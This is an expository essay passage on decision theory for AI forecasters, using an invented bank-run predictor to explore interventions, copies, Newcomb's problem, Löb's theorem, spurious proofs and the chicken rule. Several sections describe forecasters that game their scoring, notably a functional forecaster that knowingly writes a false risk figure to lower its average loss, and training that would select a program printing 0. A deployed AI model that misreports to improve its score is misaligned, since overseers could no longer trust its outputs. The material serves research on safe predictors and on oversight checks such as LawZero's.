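Separate rule nodes are also useful when somebody predicts F. For example, a trader might study F and bet on Friday about what it will print on Monday. Monday's answer can't cause Friday's bet, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend drawing an accurate prediction as an effect of the rule, with one arrow from F's rule to the bet and another to Monday's answer. This avoids a loop even if F reads the trader's bet as part of its data on Monday. Changing the rule changes the bet as well as the answer, but changing only the answer leaves the bet as it was. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that somebody has already predicted, has the same structure.

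But "changing the rule" is ambiguous if two machines share the same code. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a game in which two players running identical source code must each cooperate or defect. We can suppose that the code had compiled differently on one player's machine. This is a physical change, and it leaves the other player's rule the same because the shared code is only a common cause of the two rules. Or we can suppose that the code compiles differently in all cases, which changes both players' rules. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical intervention, and an algorithm intervention on F is the same kind of change. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that agents choose by considering changes of this kind.

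The effects of a physical change can be tested by experiment. A regulator could cut the screen's cable on randomly chosen Mondays, without telling anyone in advance, and count the runs. MacDermott and colleagues concede that no comparable method exists for logical interventions, and that we would need something like a formal theory of logical causality. Any machine that returns a blank on Monday's data is either broken or running a program other than F, so no machine can be used to test what would happen if F itself returned a blank.

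### A rating agency with a copy of F

Suppose that a rating agency buys a copy of F. Every Monday, it runs the copy on the bank's data and passes the result to its clients, some of whom have large deposits at the bank. F and the copy both return 0.25. The probabilities of a run, which are invented like the rest of the example, are as follows:

| Bank's screen | Agency's copy | Probability of a run |
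|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| blank | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | blank | 0.20 |
| blank | blank | 0.10 |

F's forecast is still accurate when both outputs are live. A register intervention on the screen gives 0.18, because the agency's clients still get their warning. An algorithm intervention gives 0.10, because it makes F return a blank wherever F runs.

The manager's purpose determines which of these figures to use as the risk "without the prediction". If he is deciding whether to unplug the screen, he should use 0.18, since unplugging it doesn't affect the agency. If he is suing the company that sells F, he will prefer 0.10, because the screen and the agency both spread F's forecast, and a comparison with 0.18 leaves out any harm the agency's copy would do by itself.

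He also can't say how much of the risk is due to the screen alone, because blanking it lowers the risk by 0.07 if the agency's copy is working and by 0.10 if it isn't.

Calling the 0.18 case a world without the prediction is odd, because F has made its prediction and people are acting on it. The agency's analysts might notice the blank screen, compare it with their own result, and conclude that the bank is hiding something. If this effect of blanking the screen were large enough, the risk could be higher than 0.25.

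Two loose cables, one at the bank and one at the agency, would produce the 0.10 case without anything impossible happening. It would also arise if the software company sent both customers a different program by mistake. Anyone who can list all the places where F's answer appears can replace the algorithm intervention with a set of register interventions.

That substitution fails if someone knows the answer without using a machine. Suppose the trader has F's code and Monday's data and works out with pencil and paper that F returns 0.25. Cutting both cables doesn't affect her, and she may still withdraw her money. Under an algorithm intervention, she would have worked out that F returns a blank. But she started from the same code and data and made no mistakes, so one of her correct steps would have to come out differently, and the intervention doesn't specify which.

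It is also unclear what counts as a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two calculators of different designs, which will give the same answer to the same sum if both work properly. By that standard, a version of F rewritten in another programming language is still F. But the agency might use last year's version, which returns 0.24 on these data, or employ an analyst who applies F's main rules from memory. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model of an agent is still connected to the agent, but more weakly. That leaves open whether last year's version goes blank when F does. A register intervention avoids the problem because it applies only to a particular screen.

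The two interventions also have different implications for the past. Suppose the software company tested F last year on a file identical to Monday's, and a predictor's training data includes the test record, which reads 0.25. If F itself returned a blank on that file, the record would have to read "blank". Under LawZero's requirement, a "do" may change only beliefs about the future, so the interventions that Bengio and colleagues describe can't be algorithm interventions.

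LawZero's safety check depends on this kind of comparison. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm too far above the level expected from abstaining. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.) Suppose the harm is a run on the bank, and the check blocks any answer that more than doubles the odds. Publishing a forecast of 0.25 gives odds of 1 to 3. If abstaining means a risk of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, publishing triples the odds and the check blocks the forecast. If abstaining means a risk of 0.18, publishing raises the odds by only about half and the check allows it.

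The check controls only what appears on the bank's screen, so 0.18 looks like the right comparison if the agency copied just the predictor. But if the agency copied the whole system, including the check, the same code runs in both places, and the agency's machine withholds the forecast whenever the bank's does. Abstaining would then be correlated with a risk of 0.10, although the bank's machine doesn't cause the agency's machine to abstain. Decision theorists disagree about whether the bank's machine should take this correlation into account.

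Past records may not show whether the agency has its own copy of F, because an agency that runs F and one that reads the bank's screen will send out the same number every Monday as long as everything works. If the agency reads the screen, blanking the screen also stops the agency's number, and the risk is 0.10. If it has a copy, the risk is 0.18. A predictor that gives the copy a probability of 60 percent should answer 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.148. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the general problem with the example that data can't show whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the reverse. In the bank's case data could help, but only data from weeks when the screen failed.

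Copies also cause a problem for safety designs in which a predictor forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. If people act on a copy's answer, the accurate forecast still depends on what the predictor returns. Suppose engineers ask F for the probability of a run with a blank screen, and the agency asks its copy the same question and passes the result to its clients. Let the probability with a blank screen be 0.08 + 0.4a, where a is the number the copy returns. (This gives 0.18 when a is 0.25, as before.) F and its copy return the same number, so an accurate answer must satisfy a = 0.08 + 0.4a, which gives about 0.133.

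The incentive to make the outcome more predictable also returns. The accurate answer, 0.133, has an expected Brier loss of 0.116. An answer of 0 lowers the risk to 0.08 and has an expected loss of 0.08. F's answer on any given Monday doesn't cause the copy's answer. But if the agency always used the same version of F as the bank, and the engineers kept whichever version had the lowest loss over many weeks, the engineers would eventually select a program that prints 0.

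## Newcomb's problem for a forecaster

The trader chose her Friday bet by working through F's code, so the bet isn't independent of F's output on Monday, even though that output can't cause it. Decision theorists have argued about this kind of connection since at least 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a man stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. He can take both boxes or only B. A predictor, whose similar past predictions were right 99 percent of the time, put the million in B if and only if she expected him to leave A behind. She has left, and nothing he does will change what is in B.

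Evidential decision theory tells him to choose the act that would be the best news. If he learned that he had taken only B, he would be 99 percent sure of a million, which is worth $990,000 on average. If he learned that he had taken both, he would expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So he should take only B. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, but their own probabilities give $990,000.)

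Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes. The money is already in box B or it isn't, so the probability that B is full, p, is the same whichever act the chooser considers. Taking only B is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so by this theory he should take both. A chooser who reasons this way can guess that the predictor predicted he would take both. For him p is about 0.01, so taking only B is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

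Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats his decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. He asks which output would have the best results, supposing that the predictor's model of him changes along with his choice. If the function returns "only B", B is 99 percent likely to be full, and if it returns "both", B is 99 percent likely to be empty. The expected values are again $990,000 for taking only B and $11,000 for taking both, so he takes only B.

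Evidential and functional decision theory recommend different choices when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and usually gives them lung cancer. A man's smoking would be evidence that he has the lesion, so under evidential decision theory he should abstain. Under causal and functional decision theory, he should smoke if he enjoys it. The lesion doesn't contain a model of how he decides, so a different decision wouldn't change it.

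Defenders of taking both boxes say that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she responds to what she expects the man to do, not to how he decides, and that he only needs to leave A behind predictably to get the million. They add that a causal decision theorist would gladly bind himself to take only B if he had the chance before the prediction. Some causal decision theorists accept this, and hold that it can be rational to want to be bound before the prediction but still take both boxes afterward.

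### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the choice and the prediction "subjunctive dependence". Two physical systems have it when the behaviour of both depends on what the same function returns. Two working calculators that both show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048 have this link, even if aliens built one of them on the far side of the universe. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours aren't linked in this way, because buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

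Causal dependence counts as a special case. If a scribe copies down what the Paris calculator shows, what she writes depends on the calculator in both senses, since she would have written something else if it had shown something else.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein apply this to agents. A functional decision theorist weighs her options by imagining interventions on her own algorithm. Such an intervention can affect a predictor even if the predictor doesn't run that algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares think the predictor only needs an accurate representation of it.

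### People who think a machine has predicted them

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran the puzzle as a behavioural experiment with 200 people, putting $1 in box A and either $3 or nothing in box B. They told half the participants that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled B accordingly, and the other half that a random picker wheel had determined the contents. In the AI group, 41 of 100 took only B, compared with 26 of 100 in the wheel group.

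No AI predicted anything. The software always put $3 in B for the AI group, so everyone there who took only B gave up a dollar and gained nothing by it. The experiment therefore shows that believing a machine has predicted one's choice can change that choice. It doesn't test whether taking only B is wise when the predictor is good, and the 26 people in the wheel group show that some participants give up a dollar even without a prediction to explain it.

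The effect was larger in a second study of 601 people, where 42 to 45 percent took only B with an AI predictor and about 15 percent did with a random generator. Naito and Shirado suggest that the AI label moves people towards evidential reasoning, but the evidence is mixed. With these payoffs, an evidential reasoner should take only B if she thinks the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62 percent on average, below that threshold, and those who took one box had similar beliefs about its accuracy to those who took two. Some explained that they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI predicted, which is a different kind of reasoning.

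The effect also occurs when the predictor is human. In a third study, which used invented situations such as a job interview, 27 percent of participants made the equivalent choice when an AI had predicted what they would do, 37 percent when a human expert had, and 11 percent when nobody had.

### A fund that predicts F

To put F in the man's position, suppose the bank covers its screen. F still produces a forecast every Monday but writes it to a sealed file. The engineers who score F open the file only after the week is over, so no depositor can react to the forecast.

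A large fund keeps its cash at the bank and has a program, G (unrelated to the replacement program called G earlier). The fund gets the bank's data on Friday, before F does. G predicts F's output by reading F's code, looking for shortcuts, and proving what it can about the result. It is not a copy of F and never runs F's code. Its predictions are right in 99 weeks out of 100. If G predicts that F will write 0.50 or more, the fund withdraws its money on Sunday and the probability of a run that week is 0.95. If G predicts a lower number or a blank, the money stays and the probability is 0.10.

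This week F writes 0.94. What would the risk have been if F had written nothing?

Under a register intervention, the file is blank but F's code and the data are unchanged. The fund acted on Sunday, so it has almost certainly withdrawn. Emptying the file therefore does not lower the risk, which is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.94. Under an algorithm intervention, F returns a blank on these data, and G, which predicts F well, has probably predicted the blank. The fund's money is then probably still at the bank, and the risk is 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.11.

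Imagining that the bank ran a different program supposes nothing impossible, but whether it gives the second answer depends on when the program changed. If a technician replaced F on Sunday night, G had already studied F and the money was gone. If the bank replaced F last spring, G would have studied the replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of their theory in which the agent asks "What if I used a different decision function?" They reject it because the predictor has studied the agent's real function, so the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts that function gets a different result, which brings back the original difficulty.

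### When the score favours a run

F's forecast of 0.94 is accurate. If F's code had returned 0.11 on the same data, that forecast would have been accurate too, because G would probably have predicted it and the fund would probably have stayed. But 0.94 has a lower expected Brier loss, about 0.055 compared with about 0.097 for 0.11, because the outcome is more certain when F forecasts 0.94.

Suppose that F selects whichever output has the lowest expected loss and starts out nearly sure that it will write a low number. If F evaluates outputs by the functional theory, it writes 0.94, because it supposes that G's prediction varies with F's output. The evidential theory leads to the same forecast, as long as F has enough doubt about its own output to condition on a high one.

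A causal F treats the fund's move as settled. It thinks the money is probably still at the bank, so it writes 0.11, and it calculates that writing 0.94 would have an expected loss of 0.79. But if it had started out expecting to write a high number, it would have inferred that the fund had left and written 0.94. In either case, F's initial expectation about its forecast leads it to make that forecast. The causal theory removes any incentive to choose the forecast that goes with a run, but F can still end up making it.

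The functional and evidential theories give different results if G uses a cruder method. Suppose F's maker puts a grey or a blue label on each forecasting program it sells. On data like these, 99 percent of the programs that write 0.50 or more have grey labels, and 99 percent of those that write less have blue ones. G reads only the label, which F can't see. An evidential F reasons as before, because writing a high number is still strong evidence that the fund has left. A functional F now treats the match between its output and G's move as a mere correlation, like the colour of the calculators, and reasons as a causal F does.

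| How F evaluates its outputs | G studies F's code | G reads F's label |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Evidential | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Functional | 0.94 | 0.11 |

The disagreement also depends on how much the fund's withdrawal raises the risk of a run. If it raised the risk only to 0.80, a week with a withdrawal would be harder to forecast than a week without one, and F would write 0.11 under all three theories.

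The functional theory gives stranger results if F can see what the fund has done. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a man who must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left a note saying that she put the bomb in the left box because she expected him to take the right one. Functional decision theory tells him to take the left box, because if his algorithm returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb there. MacAskill thinks no sensible theory could recommend this to a man who can see the bomb.

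Suppose that F's data now show whether the fund has left, and that the fund withdraws if G predicts that F would write 0.50 or more on seeing the money still there. When F sees the money, a causal or evidential F writes the correct risk, 0.10, while a functional F writes 0.50 even though it can tell that the risk is 0.10. If F's code has that rule, the fund nearly always leaves, so F gets the easier week and its average loss is about 0.050 instead of 0.090.

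So a forecaster that reasons this way would sometimes knowingly write a false number to improve its average score. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the parallel conclusion for the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. They would leave the $1,000 behind even when they could see the million in box B, because people who would take both boxes almost never find box B full.

### Worlds without other predictors

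In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues encountered this structure while discussing how to get useful and safe forecasts from language models. They feared that a model might select forecasts that make themselves true, so they considered asking it about a world in which nobody looks at its output. Covering the bank's screen is a simple case of this. But that world may contain other predictors that predict the model and expect people to read their own forecasts. In that case, what the model would have said still affects whether its forecast comes true, as F's output does through G.

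Restricting the model to questions about the past doesn't fully solve the problem either. A forecast made today can't affect last year's events. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that if similar models were already running last year, the model might reason that its output will match theirs, and choose a prediction that would come true if they all made it.

They mention training a model to follow causal decision theory, so that it disregards the effects of being predicted. They doubt that anyone could control which decision theory a model learns, or even that decision theory is the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions. The bank example gives another reason for doubt, because an F that follows causal decision theory and starts out expecting to write 0.94 will write 0.94.

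Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to ask about worlds that contain no powerful AI systems. Without G, the fund has no prediction to act on. If it leaves its money where it is, the risk is 0.10 whatever F writes.

This may mislead the manager, because his bank is in a town where G exists and the forecast is for a town without it. An unlikely condition can also lead a predictor to an unlikely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model asked to suppose that people ignore powerful predictors might infer that a deceptive AI has already taken over. The supposition that no such predictors exist also becomes less likely as they spread. Describing an alternative past in which nobody was likely to have built them could help, but the model may still treat its own existence as evidence that somebody did.

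### Which systems compute the same function?

The difference between 0.94 and 0.11 in the table's last row depends on distinguishing systems that depend on F's function from those that merely correlate with it. MacAskill argues that no fact about the world determines where to draw that line.

MacAskill's example is a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. It may compute the negative of each sum, or people in that country may use "–" to mark positive numbers, in which case it computes the same function as ours in another notation. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to read the symbols. If so, whether a functional decision theorist should take one box or two also depends on an arbitrary choice.

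A good theory of physical computation might remove the arbitrariness, but MacAskill points out that most such theories allow one process to run many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy ran the agent's algorithm under some interpretation, the agent would have to imagine that part changing too whenever it imagined choosing differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they speak of a shared function only to simplify the exposition, and take no position on what kind of thing a computation is. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, tries to do without sameness altogether. Its example is a pair of twins who run their decision procedure in rooms of different colours. Swapping the words "red" and "blue" throughout a record of the computation gives another valid record, so one can prove that the twins decide alike without requiring their programs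 to be identical.

This reply handles the foreign calculator well. Anyone who sees 7336 on our calculator can prove that the foreign one shows –7336, whichever function we say it computes. When G reaches its prediction by proof, the prediction is linked to F's output in a similar way. But the reply relies on proofs about what the programs actually do, while an algorithm intervention supposes that F does something else. We need a theory of logical counterfactuals to determine which of those proofs still hold under that false supposition.

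MacAskill's other objection is that most predictors don't compute anything like the agent's function. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, someone who knows only an agent's nationality can predict the choice better than chance. Functional decision theory would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of taking one never depended on how the predictor worked. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that the theory's defenders could accept that recommendation. MacAskill thinks they would then lose much of their reason for wanting the theory.

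There are also many cases between studying F's code and reading its label. G might skim the code, read the manual, or look up F's past forecasts. At some point between the two extremes, a functional F switches from 0.94 to 0.11. Any rule that picks the best option will switch at some point as the odds change, but here F switches even though G is right 99 percent of the time throughout and only its method differs.

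The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, raises a related problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that we know fairly well how to suppose that one event at one time had gone differently, but "this function returns A" is not about any particular time or place. He finds no answer in the paper to whether we may hold fixed what the function returns for one problem while supposing that it returns something else for another.

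In the bank's case, G's prediction depends on the answer to that question. Suppose G predicts F's output by running F on 500 old data files that resemble this week's. If F returns a blank on this week's file but gives the same answers as before on the old files, G still predicts a high number and the fund still leaves. If F's answers on the old files also change, the fund stays.

Some of this can be tested. A regulator could give G a listing of F's code altered to return a blank on this week's data, then watch whether the fund moves its money. This would show how G responds to what it reads. But the regulator has to decide which lines to change. If she adds an exception for this week's file alone, G may treat it as tampering. If she makes the program return a blank whenever withdrawals are high, she also changes what it returns on many of the old files.

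## The five-and-ten problem and its version for a forecaster

The fund's program G works by proving things about F's code. F could also prove things about its own code, including what would follow if it printed nothing. But programs that reason about themselves this way can fail at a choice as easy as whether to take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note when only the money matters.

The LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10* (2026) gives two informal versions of the failure. In one, a chooser knows that she always takes the larger sum. She reasons that if she took the $5, it would have to be the larger sum, so she should take it. In the other, she is sure that she will never take the $5. "I take the $5" is therefore false, and in logic a false statement implies anything, so she concludes that taking the $5 would make her a millionaire, and she takes it.

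People don't have this trouble. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a person who knows she will take the $10 may have odd ideas about taking the $5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. But she still sees that taking the $5 would leave her with less money. A program that relies only on logical proof may not reach that conclusion.

### A program that takes the smaller note

Demski and Garrabrant describe two programs. The universe program, U, pays out whatever amount the agent program, A, returns:

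```
U:  if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent looks for proofs about what each choice would pay:

```
A:  spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Here A() is the value that A returns. Each program can refer to its own code and the other's through a standard programming trick called quining. The proofs start from fixed axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also express facts about programs if the programs are coded as numbers.

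The notes really pay $5 and $10, but that doesn't by itself guarantee that A will find no proof with x greater than y and take the $10 by default. In these proofs, an "if … then" sentence is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. "If A() = 10 then U() = 0" is therefore true as long as A doesn't return 10.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that A can prove its way into this situation. If a system of axioms can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable",

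□(□P → P) → □P.

According to the theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. This is surprising, because it seems that any sensible system should accept that statement for every P.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable, and together with L this gives a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable. We assumed the system can prove that if P is provable, P is true. Together, these let it prove that if L is provable, then P. That is L itself, so the system has proved L. It can then prove that L is provable, and P follows.

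To apply the theorem to the banknotes, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable, with a proof that A's search can reach.
2. A finds a proof with x greater than y, so it returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. P is therefore true. The axioms are strong enough to carry out steps 1 to 4 from the code of the two programs, so they prove □P → P.
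6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. A finds a proof and takes the $5.

A's search has a time limit, so "provable" must mean "provable within the limit". A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result if the limit is high enough.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no error, because "if A takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense, but only because A takes the $5. Searching for longer doesn't fix the problem. A little doubt often doesn't either, because a program that is 95 percent sure it faces this choice can make the same argument about the case where it does.

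### Slepnev's agent and its helper

The problem arose from attempts to turn updateless decision theory into a program. Wei Dai proposed this theory, which is closely related to functional decision theory. Under it, an agent picks the policy that would have the best results if its own algorithm followed it. Vladimir Slepnev designed an agent that tries to prove how much utility each available action would yield and then takes the best one. Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs could mislead such an agent.

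*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) then gives a case where this happens. Action 1 pays 5, and any other action pays 10. A helper program gives the agent a proof, which the agent checks. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The helper looks only for a proof that action 1 pays 5 and that the alternatives pay at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the claim true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The helper gives this proof to the agent, which gets 5 instead of 10.

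In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov observed that the helper differs from an ordinary proof searcher only in that it ignores honest proofs. He saw a new danger in "oracle AI" (systems that only answer questions), because a user who acts on such a system's arguments could be led to do anything. Checking the arguments for errors wouldn't protect the user, since Slepnev's agent does check and is still misled.

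*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) works out which kinds of program are vulnerable. A program that needs only a good enough result, such as $7 or more, can act as soon as it proves that some action would achieve it. This is safe because the program then takes that action, so the "if" part of what it proved is true. A program that looks for the best action also has to prove things about actions it won't take. Even a program that keeps to a fallback unless it can prove that another action is better can go wrong, by "proving" that the fallback would pay almost nothing.

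The same distinction applies to forecasts. Suppose F prints a number p only after proving "if F prints p, the probability of a run is p". If F's axioms are true, any number it prints this way is accurate, because printing p makes the "if" part true. The manager's question about an empty screen is different, because it concerns an output that F doesn't give.

### F searches for a proof about its own silence

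As an invented example, suppose a program W computes whether there will be a run on the bank, given what F prints. There is no chance involved, and if the screen is empty, W returns "no run". The manager asks what would happen if F printed nothing, and F searches for a proof of either of these sentences:

- RUN: if F prints nothing, there is a run.
- QUIET: if F prints nothing, there is no run.

If F finds a proof of RUN first, it prints "run" and stops. If it finds a proof of QUIET first, it prints "no run" and stops. If it never finds either, the screen stays empty.

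Suppose that RUN is provable. F will eventually find a proof of it, unless it finds a proof of QUIET first and stops. Either way, F prints something, so "F prints nothing" is false, which makes RUN true. This argument uses only F's code, so F's axioms can prove that if RUN is provable, RUN is true. By Löb's theorem, RUN is provable. The same argument with RUN and QUIET swapped shows that QUIET is provable too.

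RUN and QUIET don't contradict each other, and together they imply that F prints something, which it does. But F prints whichever conclusion it reaches first, so its forecast for the silent world depends on the order of its search. If the programmers had listed the possible proofs in a different order, F might have given the opposite forecast for the same bank.

The derivation uses no facts about what W does, so F could prove in the same way that if it printed nothing, any event, however absurd, would follow.

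The argument about the banknotes needed an agent that takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 if it doesn't. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the argument needs an extra assumption for an agent that records what it can prove about each note and then compares them. This agent must know enough about the order of its own search to be sure that, if it could prove that the $10 pays nothing, it would find that proof before any proof that the $10 pays something else. F needs no such knowledge, because any answer it prints, right or wrong, makes "F prints nothing" false.

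The derivation does assume that F's axioms are strong enough for Löb's theorem, as those of Peano arithmetic are, and that F searches every possible proof, or at least searches far enough to reach the spurious ones. If F stops too early, it may find only a legitimate proof, or none.

F also has to give its answer in the place the question is about. If the question was about Monday's screen and F emailed its answer to the manager, answering wouldn't make "F prints nothing" false. But if F had already printed 0.25 on the screen on Monday, RUN and QUIET would both be provable without Löb's theorem, because a proof could retrace F's calculation.

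Demski and Garrabrant say they study such cases because the cases reveal a confusion about what it means to consider an option one won't take, even when everything else about the situation is known. Their reason is not a worry that future machines will get into trouble by working out their own actions. The example of F is likewise an idealisation, and it shows that "whatever F can prove about an empty screen" is not a usable definition of what would happen if F printed nothing.

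### Short proofs first

F could check the shortest proofs first. QUIET has a short, genuine proof, which starts from the assumption that the screen is empty and follows a few lines of W's code to the result "no run". A spurious proof of RUN has to include a description of F's code and the steps of Löb's argument, so it is probably much longer. F therefore prints "no run", which is correct. Demski and Garrabrant find that an agent choosing between the banknotes also takes the $10 if it looks at short proofs first.

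This works only while W is simple. If W simulates ten thousand depositors hour by hour, a genuine proof has to follow the whole simulation and could run to billions of lines. The spurious proofs stay about the same length because they don't have to include the long computation, as Slepnev pointed out about his own example.

The first proof F found would then be spurious, whether it proved RUN or QUIET. The spurious proofs of the two sentences follow the same pattern, so small differences in notation could determine which one F finds first. If F's language has a symbol for "run" and expresses "no run" as "not run", QUIET is one symbol longer than RUN, and F would probably print "run". If the programmers had instead chosen a symbol for "quiet" and written "run" as "not quiet", F would probably print "no run".

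In that case F would be right by luck. Slepnev describes an agent that takes the correct action because of a spurious proof, and nobody could detect this from the action alone. Similarly, an engineer who ran W with an empty screen would find F's forecast correct, and might trust F's next forecast too.

Another version of the idea considers how a proof works as well as its length. In the comments on Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), a reader suggested dismissing "if P then Q" as silly when the easiest way to prove it is to show that P is false or that Q is true regardless. The reply was that someone could set up the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, exposing the test to traps based on Löb's theorem.

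### Eisenstat's counterexample

Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could identify genuine counterfactuals in general. Roughly, if there is a short proof of "if P then Q", and "if P then not Q" has only much longer proofs or none, then Q is what would happen if P were true. Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which this rule gives the wrong answer.

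The agent can take action 1 or action 2. It gets 5 for action 2. It gets 10 for action 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

Mathematicians generally believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 ought to pay 10. But suppose that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10:

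1. It got 10, so Peano arithmetic is consistent.
2. It took action 1, so its search succeeded, and Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 leads to 10.
3. Peano arithmetic can also confirm that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes action 1.
4. It therefore proves that the agent gets 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
5. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

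The supposition leads to a contradiction, so if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, and it can't prove the opposite. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

Limiting the length of the agent's proof search doesn't help. The agent takes action 2, and anyone can prove this by running the agent, so both "action 1 leads to 0" and "action 1 leads to 10" are provable. The misleading proof that action 1 leads to 0 stays short, growing only with the logarithm of the limit, but every proof that action 1 leads to 10 is longer than the limit, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

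Eisenstat blames step 2, which is an inference from the action back to its cause. A causal intervention would rule out that inference, and he thinks the example shows that we don't yet have a good equivalent of causal intervention for logic.

A forecaster can make the same mistake without any self-reference. Suppose F is again an ordinary program, which prints a blank only if withdrawals exceed deposits by more than a tenth. In W, withdrawals that high cause a run whatever the screen shows. This week withdrawals were normal. An engineer writes a separate program to find out what would happen if F printed a blank, and this program tries short proofs first.

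A few lines of F's code show that if F prints nothing, withdrawals are high. One line of W shows that if withdrawals are high, there is a run. Together these give a short proof of RUN. Proving QUIET takes far longer because the program would have to add up every transaction of the week, so it outputs "run". But W returns "no run" for this week's transactions and an empty screen. Like the auditor's conditioning on a blank, the program's proof shows only what a blank would indicate.

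### Leaving F's code out

The engineer could avoid these problems by replacing F's output in W with a variable, s, and proving what W returns for each value of s. With this week's transactions and s = blank, W returns "no run". The proof doesn't use F's code, so it doesn't depend on whether F actually prints a blank. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could evaluate its options correctly in much the same way, by considering what the universe would do with each possible policy instead of reasoning about its own code.

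This is a register intervention carried out by proof, so it leaves the rating agency's copy of F unchanged unless the engineer also finds that copy in W and replaces its output. Benson-Tilsen keeps the agent's own code in the proofs because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

### The chicken rule

Nesov and Slepnev found a repair that keeps the program's code in the proofs. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent first checks, for every action, whether its axioms prove that it won't take that action. If they do, it takes the action immediately. Otherwise it compares the utility of each action. Decision theorists call the first step "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

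If the axioms proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would take it, and the axioms would have proved something false. So if everything the axioms prove is true, they can't prove this. They do prove that taking the $10 pays 10. If they also proved that it pays nothing, the two results together would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, so there can't be a spurious proof that it pays nothing.

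The programmers apply the rule to the proof-searching version of F by having F first check whether its axioms prove that it will print something. If they do, F leaves the screen blank. True axioms then can't prove both RUN and QUIET, because together these imply that F prints something. QUIET has a genuine proof, even if it is very long, so RUN has no proof. F therefore prints "no run" whatever order it searches in.

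Benson-Tilsen asked whether a better choice of search order could do the same job. His agent goes through the possible payoffs of each action in some order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10. If the agent starts by checking whether the $5 note pays 5 and whether the $10 note pays 0, it takes the $5. If it starts by checking whether each note pays 10, it takes the $10.

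Starting the search with the highest payoff works like the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action yields the highest payoff, so it would take the action, contradicting the proof. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this type, no other search order guarantees the best choice when the true payoffs aren't known in advance.

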